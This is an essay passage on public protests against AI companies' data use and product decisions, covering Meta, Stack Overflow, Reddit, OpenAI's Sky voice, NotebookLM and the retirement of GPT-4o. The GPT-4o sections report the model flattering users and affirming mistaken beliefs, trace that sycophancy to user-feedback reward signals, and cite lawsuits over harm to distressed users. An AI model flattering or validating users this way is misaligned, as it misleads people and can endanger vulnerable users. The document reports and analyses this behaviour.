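Meta's plans for Europe show how a regulator can add to the effect of public anger. Meta intended to start training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts in late June 2024, unless users filled in a form to object. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries, arguing that Meta needed people's consent first. In mid-June Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the European Union. Americans who objected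 had no equivalent regulator to complain to. The United States has no national law protecting online privacy, and such training was probably already happening there, according to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*, an Associated Press report from July 2024.

Brazil's regulator went further that month and banned the training, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $8,820) for each day that Meta disobeyed. Meta called this a "step backwards for innovation". The regulator lifted the ban about two months later, after Meta agreed to inform people better and make it easier to object.

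The European pause lasted almost a year. In December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities said in a joint opinion that a developer could, under certain conditions, rely on its own "legitimate interest" instead of people's consent. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead, and a few days before training began on 27 May, a German court refused to stop it. By then the Irish regulator had obtained a longer notice period, a simpler objection form and more filtering of personal details, but Europeans who didn't want their data used still had to opt out.

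Complaints from noyb helped bring the matter before the regulators, so their role was not entirely separate from the public protest. But protest had not stopped Meta in places where nobody could order it to stop.

### Stack Overflow sells its archive

Programmers answer one another's questions for free on Stack Overflow. In May 2024 the site agreed to give OpenAI access to its archive through a paid data service. ChatGPT would credit the site's community, and Stack Overflow would use OpenAI's models in its own products (OpenAI, *API Partnership with Stack Overflow*, 2024). The companies did not announce a price.

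In *Productivity Gain, Community Strain*, Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026) studied how contributors reacted to the news. The announcement received 1,065 more downvotes than upvotes from the site's users, and the announcement of an earlier deal with Google received 459 more. The researchers read 81 influential posts about these deals and two other announcements, and found people complaining that they got no credit, no money and no way to refuse. "We are literally curating Google's data set for free," one wrote. People who are content with a deal seldom join an argument about it, so this sample probably exaggerates the hostility among users as a whole.

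Some contributors tried to take their work back by overwriting their answers, since the site would not let them delete them. According to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*, one user replaced their highest-rated answers with a protest message and said that within an hour moderators had restored the originals and suspended the account for seven days. Scholtz and colleagues found a spike in such restorations around the time of the announcement.

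Prashanth Chandrasekar, Stack Overflow's chief executive, said in the ABC News report that defacing answers was "not acceptable behavior" and that the protesters numbered in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users. That comparison somewhat understates the protest's significance, because most of those users presumably come to read, and the site depends on the much smaller number who write good answers. Still, a few hundred people overwriting text that moderators can quickly restore pose little threat.

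Moderators had protested more disruptively a year earlier, when Stack Overflow overturned a ban on AI-written answers. In response, 125 of them signed a strike letter, and from June to August 2023 strikers stopped closing bad questions and handling complaints. Scholtz and colleagues found a visible dip in closed questions during the strike. Stack Overflow needed the moderators to keep working, but it already had the answers that OpenAI wanted.

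Stack Overflow's deal with OpenAI survived. In ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026), Chandrasekar still lists OpenAI as a data partner, alongside Google Cloud and Microsoft. Oh reports in *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI* that the company's annual revenue has roughly doubled since ChatGPT appeared, to $115 million. The company now earns its money mainly from business software, and also from data licensing.

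Many programmers left Stack Overflow, but the OpenAI deal cannot explain most of the decline. They posted about 1.34 million questions in 2022 and 789,000 in 2023, before the deal was signed. By 2025 the figure was 109,000, and in July 2026 it was 1,442 for the month, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). Developers who spoke to ITPro said that they or their teams now turn to AI first. Scholtz and colleagues do not claim that the AI deals caused the exodus, but they worry that a shrinking community will leave future models with worse data. That would eventually hurt the companies buying the data too, but too late and too indirectly to help anyone who objected in 2024.

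### Reddit and the publishers

Reddit, a collection of discussion forums that volunteers moderate, has disclosed more about its prices. Google pays it roughly $60 million a year, according to Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google's (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal*. *Selling Data for AI May Be Publishers' Salvation*, by the investor Tunguz, reports that before Reddit added OpenAI as a customer in May 2024, it expected more than $66 million from data deals that year, about 6 percent of its revenue. Oh gives a much higher figure for 2024, over $200 million. That figure may be a misreading of the $203 million that Reddit disclosed as the total value of contracts lasting two to three years.

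Reddit did not try to punish the users who protested. The ABC News report suggests that it could not easily have done so, because moderators have so much control over their own forums. Reddit also insisted that companies needed its approval to take posts in bulk, but none of this gave contributors a share of the money.

In May 2024 Informa, the parent company of Taylor & Francis, announced that Microsoft would pay an initial fee of at least $10 million for access to its data, including scholarly books and articles. Academic authors complained that nobody had told them about the deal or given them a chance to refuse. Taylor & Francis replied that it was protecting their rights and would pay royalties where their contracts required it. Informa kept the deal and signed another that year.

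HarperCollins, a general-market publisher, asked its authors before licensing their books for AI training. In November 2024 it offered $5,000 per book for a three-year licence, split equally between author and publisher. Each author could decline, and at least one did so publicly. The publisher probably had to ask, because its authors generally keep their copyright, while academic authors often sign it away.

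### Why protest rarely stops a sale

Contributors to Stack Overflow had given up control of their work long before the site's deal with OpenAI. Under the site's terms, every contribution is "perpetually and irrevocably licensed" to the company. Each answer also carries a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse it if they credit the author and share the result on the same terms. Contributors argued that these conditions mean little once a model has been trained on millions of answers. They may be right, but by 2024 some chatbots had already been trained on everything on the site, and cancelling the deal would not have removed anyone's work from them.

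Leaving is also harder for a contributor than for a WeTransfer customer. Illustrators and actors who disliked WeTransfer's terms could send their next file with a rival service. A programmer who leaves Stack Overflow gives up a reputation score that might help with finding a job, and a Reddit moderator who quits leaves behind the people in the forum. "There's nowhere to go except just completely going offline," Sarah Gilbert, a Reddit moderator who studies online communities at Cornell University, said in the ABC News report. This is close to the most difficult kind of exit in Hirschman's theory, and contributors' old posts stay on the site even if they leave.

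The company that wants the data is usually separate from the platform that hosts it. Contributors directed their anger at Stack Overflow, while OpenAI received the archive. Those who subscribed to ChatGPT could have cancelled, but OpenAI had many other customers who would welcome better answers about code.

Money may matter more than any of these obstacles. Professionals can't easily give up Photoshop, yet Adobe conceded quickly because, by its own account, the promise cost it nothing. Anthropic and Meta kept their plans even though they dealt directly with the people whose data they wanted, rather than through a broker. A platform that cancels a sale loses revenue immediately, and contributors can offer little to replace it.

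### Platforms against AI companies in 2026

In 2026 Reddit's main disputes over data have been with AI companies and its own investors. *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that its shares fell 21 percent on 31 July, their worst day since the company went public, after it failed to announce a new licensing deal. Its revenue had just risen 61 percent in a year. King measured how investors punish companies that attract a boycott, but Reddit's investors punished it for not licensing enough of its users' posts. Data licensing was still a small part of Reddit's business. By PPC Land's figures, it brought in $36 million in a recent quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising.

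Reddit has also fought unpaid use of its posts. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic for allegedly training on them without permission. In October 2026 it said it would test a version of the site that only logged-in users can read, partly to keep AI companies from copying posts and partly to improve its advertising, according to *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026). Stack Overflow has less to bargain with. PPC Land points to its permissive licence and its shortage of new questions. Because of that shortage, the archive it sells increasingly describes older tools.

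Reddit's agreement with Google is the deal most likely to end. Insider Monkey reported in July that Reddit might give up the $60 million a year because Google's AI answers let people read what Redditors wrote without visiting Reddit. If Reddit ends the deal, it will be because of lost traffic, and contributors' objections to the sale will have had little influence.

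## The ChatGPT voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson

In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky after the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like her. In the 2013 film *Her*, Johansson had voiced a computer system that a lonely man falls in love with. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had twice asked her to voice ChatGPT. These requests, her role in the film and her lawyers made her complaint much harder to ignore than those of the programmers who objected to the sale of their Stack Overflow answers.

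### From the casting call to the apology

According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), its casting directors advertised for actors on 10 May 2023 and heard from more than 400 in under a week. They shortlisted 14 actors, and OpenAI chose five, whom it recorded in San Francisco in June and July. On 11 September Altman spoke to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice, and a week later she declined through her agent. OpenAI launched the five voices, including Sky, on 25 September.

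Some listeners noticed the resemblance immediately. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), The Washington Post wrote at the time that Sky sounded "somewhat similar" to Johansson. But Sky stayed in ChatGPT for almost eight months before there was a major outcry.

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a new model that could speak with much more emotion. In one video it complimented an employee on "rocking an OpenAI hoodie", and in another it told someone, "oh stop it, you're making me blush". Many viewers found this oddly flirtatious, according to *Scarlett Johansson says she's 'shocked, angered and in disbelief'* (Grantham-Philips, 2024). Altman posted only the word "her" on X that day. Johansson's husband, Colin Jost, soon had to read a joke about the voice's resemblance to hers on *Saturday Night Live*.

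Altman approached Johansson again just before the demonstration. OpenAI says this was on 10 May and that he asked whether she might join later as an additional voice. Johansson said it was two days before the demonstration and that the system was released before they could talk. Her lawyers then wrote two letters asking exactly how OpenAI had made Sky. OpenAI says it had been discussing her concerns with her team since 15 May. It paused the voice on 19 May. According to *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel* (Gerut, 2024), she published her statement the next day, hours after OpenAI announced the pause on X.

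In the statement, which Quartz printed in full, Johansson said she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" that Altman "would pursue a voice that sounded so eerily similar to mine". She took his post as a hint that the similarity was intentional. She said OpenAI "reluctantly agreed" to take Sky down. She also called for legislation to protect people's likenesses, as did actors' unions and the sponsors of the NO FAKES bill.

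Altman replied that Sky's voice was not Johansson's and was "never intended to resemble hers". He said that OpenAI had cast Sky's voice actress before contacting Johansson and had paused Sky out of respect for Johansson. He apologised for not communicating better.

OpenAI had already removed Sky when most of the public learned that Johansson was angry, so her lawyers' letters more likely prompted the removal than the outcry that followed her statement. Legal and public pressure are hard to separate here, though, because a letter from a film star's lawyers also carries the threat of a public statement, and people were already joking about the voice. The later outcry probably made OpenAI disclose more. OpenAI added Altman's first approach to Johansson to its published timeline only on 22 May, two days after she had revealed it.

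### Cloned, imitated or merely similar

People argued about whether OpenAI had cloned Johansson's voice, whether it had looked for someone who sounded like her, and whether a resemblance would be wrong even without cloning.

Some people on social media suspected that OpenAI had built Sky from the soundtrack of *Her*. This was technically plausible, since OpenAI had a model that could copy a voice from 15 seconds of speech, but the evidence against it is strong. The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show* (2024) draws on interviews with people involved in the casting and on documents that OpenAI shared. It reports that OpenAI hired the actress who voiced Sky in June 2023, months before Altman first contacted Johansson. The reporters also listened to brief recordings of the actress's first voice test, in which her natural voice sounded identical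 to Sky. OpenAI chose which documents to share, but the casting directors and the actress's agent supported its account.

NPR asked speech researchers at Arizona State University to compare Johansson's voice with Sky. They used several AI models to measure how similar Sky, as heard in the May demonstrations, was to the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98 percent of the others, according to Connecticut Public's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024). Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell often scored as closer still. Sky was slightly higher in pitch and more expressive, while Johansson was slightly breathier. The researchers also estimated the size of the throat, mouth and nasal passages that would produce each voice, and the two vocal tracts were the same length. Visar Berisha, who led the work,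 concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical". A synthetic media expert found no match, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson's real voice* (2024).

The 98 percent figure shows that the resemblance listeners heard was real. But it is less remarkable than it sounds, because roughly a dozen of the 600 actresses could still sound as much like Johansson or more. OpenAI had also asked for a particular kind of voice, and anyone who fits that description is more likely to sound like Johansson than an actress picked at random is.

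It is harder to tell whether OpenAI wanted the resemblance. The casting flier described by The Washington Post called for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging [and] charismatic" voices. The agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to the actress. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, made the final choice alone and that Altman was on a world tour for much of the casting. Murati told NPR that she hadn't known what Johansson's voice sounded like until people began comparing it to Sky's.

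On the other hand, Altman had called *Her* his favourite film about AI, tried twice to hire its star and posted its title on the day of the demonstration. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told The Washington Post that OpenAI would have to explain why Altman contacted Johansson so soon before the launch if nobody had wanted Sky to sound like her. Altman may have wanted the publicity of a famous name whatever Sky sounded like, and his post may have referred to the idea of a talking computer. But NPR could not establish whether he had privately suggested Johansson as a model to the people casting Sky. Somebody could also have liked a voice because it recalled the film without saying so, and no casting document would record that.

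### Midler v. Ford

American courts had already dealt with a company that hired a sound-alike after a star refused. The relevant law is the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. In the United States, this right comes mainly from state law.

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, made a series of television commercials with songs from the 1970s. It wanted the original singers, but Bette Midler's manager turned it down. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years. It played her Midler's record of "Do You Want To Dance" and told her to sound as much like it as possible. Many of Hedwig's friends told her they had thought Midler was singing.

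Midler sued and lost in the first court, which compared the defendants' conduct to that of "the average thief" but found no law against it. The appeal court disagreed. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, Judge Noonan (1988) explained that copyright did not protect her, because the agency had a licence for the song and nobody can copyright a voice. California's publicity statute did not apply either, because it covers the use of a person's own voice and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. But he found that California's common law, which judges develop through their decisions, protects a person's identity more broadly, reasoning that "a voice is as distinctive and personal as a face."

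Noonan kept the ruling narrow, saying that not every imitation of a voice in advertising is unlawful. A company commits a wrong when it has a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice "deliberately imitated in order to sell a product". He treated the approach to Midler as evidence that her voice had value to the agency. She received $400,000, and the singer Tom Waits later won a similar case against the snack maker Frito-Lay, according to *J385*, a University of Oregon course page on communication law.

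Mitch Glazier, the head of the American recording industry's trade association, told The Washington Post that Johansson might have a strong case. Her voice is well known, and Noonan's reasoning about identity would seem to apply to her even though she is known mainly as an actress. It would be harder to show that OpenAI deliberately imitated her voice. Hedwig had instructions to copy a particular record, whereas Sky's actress, by every account from those involved, had no such instructions and spoke in her own voice. OpenAI withdrew Sky before any court could consider the point.

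A rule against all resemblance would also harm people who happen to sound like somebody famous. The actress behind the ChatGPT voice said in a statement that the backlash "feels personal being that it's just my natural voice". OpenAI pays its voice actors for as long as it uses their voices, so she may have lost income when the company paused hers. She had done nothing wrong, even if somebody at OpenAI was pleased that she sounded like Johansson.

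### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI called the withdrawal a pause, but Sky was not among the nine voices it offered when it rolled out Advanced Voice Mode, the new version for GPT-4o, to paying subscribers in September 2024. This concession was durable compared with the reversals described so far. It was also easy to make, since OpenAI had four other voices and could hire more actors.

Most of OpenAI's limits on voice cloning came before the dispute, so they were not a response to it. OpenAI developed its cloning model, Voice Engine, in late 2022. The model can imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample, without extra training for each voice. Voice Engine powered ChatGPT's original voices, but OpenAI let only a small group of partners use it to clone others. On 29 March 2024, more than six weeks before the GPT-4o demonstration, OpenAI announced in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of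 Synthetic Voices* (2024) that it would not release the tool widely for the time being. The partners had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and OpenAI watermarked the audio so that it could trace it.

OpenAI also suggested in March that any wide release of such technology should come with a "no-go voice list", which would block new voices that sounded too much like prominent people. Such a check might have flagged Sky, but OpenAI had proposed it for voices that other people would create, and Sky was already in OpenAI's own product.

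OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (June 2024) confirmed that GPT-4o would speak only in preset voices recorded by professional actors, and presented this as a continuation of OpenAI's caution over Voice Engine. GPT-4o needed a stronger guardrail because it generates sound directly. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) reports that in rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI trained the model to keep to its assigned voice and added a separate classifier that monitors the audio and stops the output if the voice changes. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4 percent of its alarms in English were false.

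These safeguards would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing Sky, because the classifier checks whether ChatGPT is using a voice that OpenAI has approved, and OpenAI had approved Sky. They protect people from having their voices copied by a machine, but Johansson was complaining about a resemblance, which could arise from the choice of actor. The testing that informed the safeguards began in March, before the dispute, so the dispute can at most have given OpenAI another reason to continue.

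OpenAI has since made voice creation more widely available, but it remains cautious about voices made from recordings. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to custom voices, but only for customers OpenAI considers eligible. To copy a voice, OpenAI now requires a recording of the speaker reading a fixed consent statement. The system rejects the request if the speaker departs from the script or if the voice sample comes from a different person. In July 2026, OpenAI also began adding an inaudible watermark, SynthID, to supported audio from its newest voice models (*Introducing GPT‑Live*, OpenAI, 2026). A watermark can help show that a recording is synthetic, but not whether the voice sounds too much like someone else's.

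All customers of OpenAI's developer service can now also create a voice from a written description of qualities such as accent, age, pitch and texture. This requires no consent recording, because the voice isn't copied from a recording. OpenAI tells customers not to ask for an imitation of a named person or fictional character, but they could presumably describe a husky, warm American woman in her thirties and keep trying until they liked the result. A resemblance like Sky's is therefore easier to produce than it was in 2023.

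### David Greene and NotebookLM

Google faces a similar complaint over NotebookLM, a research tool that can turn documents into a podcast with two AI hosts. David Greene, a former host of NPR's *Morning Edition*, says the male host sounds like him. Reviewers noticed the likeness soon after the feature appeared in September 2024, and one called the voice "eerily" like Greene's. Greene sued in California in January 2026. The complaint, Boies Schiller Flexner's *Greene v. Google* (2026), alleges that Google trained the voice on his recordings and never approached him. Google called the allegations "baseless" and said the voice is based on a professional actor it paid, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

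Greene's main technical evidence comes from a voice-recognition company he consulted. The company was 53 to 60 percent confident that Google had used his voice in training, on a scale from −100 to 100 percent where it regards anything above 50 as relatively high. It found little or no similarity between the AI host and other NPR presenters. These results are suggestive, but the scale is the company's own, and the Arizona State comparison shows how closely unrelated people's voices can match.

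Greene may not need to prove that Google used his recordings, because his complaint also alleges that Google deliberately made the host sound like him, by whatever means. Google argued that the case was really about copyright and belonged in federal court, but the federal judge sent it back to state court. The judge found that Greene was objecting to the voice NotebookLM produces, whatever went into it, and that Midler's case applies to imitation by AI as well as by people, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026). In October a California judge rejected Google's argument that the complaint had no legal basis even if its allegations were true, so Google must now answer it (Coats, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, 2026).

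Neither judge has decided whether Google imitated Greene. If the voice is an actor's, he may run into the same problem with California's statute that Midler did, and would then have to show deliberate imitation under the common law. He has no evidence like Altman's two approaches to Johansson or the "her" post. The public was also far less angry on his behalf than on Johansson's, and the voice was still NotebookLM's default when he sued, more than a year after reviewers first remarked on it. But a lawsuit may let him demand Google's records of how it chose the actor, whereas OpenAI could choose which casting records to show reporters.

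## The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model it had demonstrated with the Sky voice, from ChatGPT. Many users demanded it back, even though it was known to flatter people and encourage their mistaken beliefs. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Users protested again when OpenAI removed it in February 2026, but the company did not bring it back.

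### The flattering update

AI developers call this tendency sycophancy. GPT-4o became much more sycophantic with an update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. Users complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it answered that the idea "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025). They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times.

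OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) blames the way the company trained the update. In part of that training, the model writes answers, software scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. In April OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

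The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries a new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Four employees said that these users preferred the update's answers and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that the new version, known internally as HH, felt off and was too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released HH.

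By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw the GPT‑4o update. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an older version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up.

OpenAI had its own reasons to agree with the complaints, since its published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy. But it learned about the problem from those complaints, because its measurements had missed it. Return rates measure what Hirschman called exit, and these users were not leaving.

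OpenAI only partly corrected the problem. It went back to a version from late March, called GG, although Altman said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before releasing a model and to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release. That promise may have mattered more than the withdrawal, because most people were still using GG in the following months.

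### GPT-5 and the first protest

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, made it the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It presented the change as technical progress. GPT-5 was also less flattering and more willing to challenge delusions. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5 gave poor answers in mental health emergencies over 25 percent less often than GPT-4o.

Complaints soon filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit. Some people had lost a tool they used at work, or suspected ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper models. Others described a more personal loss, including one user who called the change a bait-and-switch in a post with 10,000 upvotes and credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. By Sunday Altman had said GPT-4o would return and called the sudden removal of models people depended on for work "a mistake", according to Platformer's *Three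 big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. He also promised to show users which model was answering them.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Only paying customers got GPT-4o back. That autumn OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations to safer models, so a subscriber who chose GPT-4o might get another model's answers when in distress.

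The return of GPT-4o is unusually good evidence that backlash constrained a company. OpenAI had just made GPT-5 the centre of its product, and it reversed part of that decision within three days. No law required it to keep an old model available, and it had no obvious reason to plan such a quick reversal. Many of the protesters were paying OpenAI every month, which gave them an advantage over the illustrators and programmers who had objected to AI training. The concession was also easy to make, because OpenAI already had the model and needed only to put it back in a menu.

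### What the #Keep4o posts show

Many of the protesters used the hashtag #Keep4o. For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University collected the public English-language posts on X that contained the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. Leaving out advertisements and duplicates, there were 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and marked it for ten themes, such as treating the model as a companion or using it to automate work.

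About 27 percent of the posts showed emotional attachment and 13 percent showed dependence on GPT-4o for work, including 6 percent that showed both. One user had a companion called Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had relied on the model as a partner in a creative business and called losing it without notice "a huge blow".

To examine why so many people wrote about their rights, Lai used lists of words and phrases to score how strongly each post described a loss of choice, and to check whether it also used the language of rights, such as "consent" or "user control". This language appeared in 28 percent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15 percent of those that did not. It appeared in 52 percent of posts that described the loss in the strongest words, such as "forced". Mentions of lost choice had no clear link with expressions of grief. Lai concluded that the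 forced removal of choice had turned individual complaints into a collective protest about rights.

The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. Only 31 posts used the strongest words, so the 52 percent is 16 posts. Another 41 posts said plainly that users had no choice, without using words like "forced", and these were no more likely than the rest to mention rights. The word lists also missed roughly nine in ten of the posts that human readers thought described a loss of choice. And someone who writes that a company "forced" a change on them will naturally write about consent too.

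A bigger problem is that every post in the sample already carried a protest hashtag. A researcher would also need complaints that never became protests to find out what turns one into the other. Lai does describe the results as associations that cannot establish a cause.

The percentages also describe posts rather than people. The ten busiest accounts wrote 28 percent of the posts, and one account wrote 79 posts. The sample covers nine days on one platform, and most people who had used GPT-4o posted nothing. Lai adds that people may exaggerate their grief for a public audience.

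The posts help explain why these users complained instead of leaving. Lai found few who talked about moving to another service. Someone who thinks a companion exists only in GPT-4o can't take it to a competitor, and cancelling a subscription would not bring it back. These users could have stopped paying, but leaving would have felt like abandoning the companion they wanted to save.

### Replika's users in 2023

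Replika had faced a similar revolt two years earlier. Its whole business was a companion feature, meaning a chatbot design intended or widely used for friendship, romance or emotional support. In early February 2023 the app stopped taking part in erotic role-play. PC Gamer found no official notice of the change and reported a surge of one-star reviews. Travis Butterworth, who had designated his chatbot Lily Rose as his wife, found that she now rebuffed him. He told Tong (2023), in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, that she was "a shell of her former self". Another user said the company had "lobotomized" his companion.

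Italy's data protection authority had just banned Replika, citing reports that minors and emotionally fragile people could access sexual content. Eugenia Kuyda, the company's chief executive, denied that the ban or pressure from investors had caused the change, and said she had wanted to set safety and ethical standards. According to The Decoder, she did not think the company could yet make an unfiltered chatbot safe for everyone. Replika's former head of AI, Artem Rodichev, told Tong that sexual role-play had been part of the business model because it helped sell subscriptions, though Kuyda disputed that the company had lured people with promises of sex. The change affected Replika's 250,000 paying subscribers, whose $69.99 annual fee let them make the chatbot a romantic partner.

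In late March 2023 Kuyda partly gave way and let people who had joined before 1 February, but not newer users, return to the earlier version. OpenAI made a similar concession in 2025. Both companies restored the old product for existing customers who had something to lose and kept the new rules for many of the rest.

In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that an update to the Replika app made users feel that their companion had lost its identity. Users who felt this more strongly mourned more and thought less of the new version. In a further study, users of AI companions reported feeling closer to the companion than to their best human friend. The researchers supported their analysis of the update with experiments, which makes it harder to dismiss the grief in the #Keep4o posts as a performance for social media.

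OpenAI might have expected some of this. Replika had used OpenAI's technology in 2020, and OpenAI's staff saw distraught users write that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested the model's answers about suicide and eating disorders and sometimes got disturbingly detailed guidance. Employees argued over whether to allow such uses, and the two companies eventually parted ways. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

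### Benefit and harm

Both people who loved GPT-4o and people who sued over it often described its readiness to affirm whatever a user felt. According to OODA Loop, a user named Estrella believed the model had helped him cope with chronic pain and prompted him to reconcile with his parents. He said thousands of people believed they were alive because of the model.

In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. They claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative (Fortune, 2025). The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, said the cases showed ChatGPT isolating people from their families and friends and drawing them into distorted thinking. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, had already sued in August.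 Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

Neither the testimonials nor the lawsuits show how common these experiences were. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, had gathered about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for over a year, so it would probably account for most of the cases even if it were no more dangerous than other models.

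OpenAI published its own estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare answers from GPT-4o and an updated GPT-5 in difficult conversations. The table adds rough numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Rough number of people | Reduction in undesired answers, GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o |
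|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% |

The shares cover users of all ChatGPT models, and they do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in how it measures them can change the results a lot. OpenAI also wrote the definitions of a good answer, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

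The comparison with GPT-4o is more useful because the protesters wanted that model instead of GPT-5. It suggests that GPT-4o was clearly worse for people in a crisis. However, the clinicians rated an October version of GPT-5, not the August version the protesters had rejected. The August version still had serious weaknesses. It scored 50 percent on OpenAI's automated test for emotional reliance, which uses deliberately hard conversations, while the October version scored 97 percent.

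In an earlier study, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, but lonely or unhappy people may also talk to chatbots more. The researchers suggested reminding people to take breaks during long sessions, an idea OpenAI did not pursue until months later, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

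None of this research measured everyday comfort, which is what the protesters said they had lost. GPT-4o could have comforted many people and still been dangerous for a much smaller number.

### The retirement

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with several other old models. It said that almost everyone had moved to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It added that the earlier protest had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. Developers could keep using GPT-4o in their own products.

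OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping GPT-4o partly because they found it hard to contain its potential for harm and wanted people to use safer models, according to people briefed on the decision (The Wall Street Journal, republished by To Vima). The company's public announcement did not mention harm as a reason. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said that newer models had more guardrails against "bad attachments" (newscontroller, *OpenAI is officially killing GPT-4o and users are freaking out (again)*, 2026).

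More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, and one woman told the BBC that she was in tears over the death of her AI husband, Barry (Small, 2026). OpenAI still retired the model on the announced date, about six months after bringing it back.

### Why the second protest failed

OpenAI gave no warning in August, and Altman apologized mostly for that. In January it gave 15 days' notice, far less than the several months Platformer had recommended, though subscribers had known since August that OpenAI wanted to replace the model. The notice removed one fair complaint, especially for people who needed time to change how they worked. It did little for those losing a companion, who still had no choice. If Lai is right that forced removal drives this sort of protest, two weeks' warning should not have been enough to calm it.

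The small number of people using GPT-4o probably mattered more. When OpenAI first removed the model, it could not know how many subscribers would cancel. By January, it had months of data on which models they chose. Bringing GPT-4o back in August had therefore given OpenAI the usage figure it later cited to justify retiring the model.

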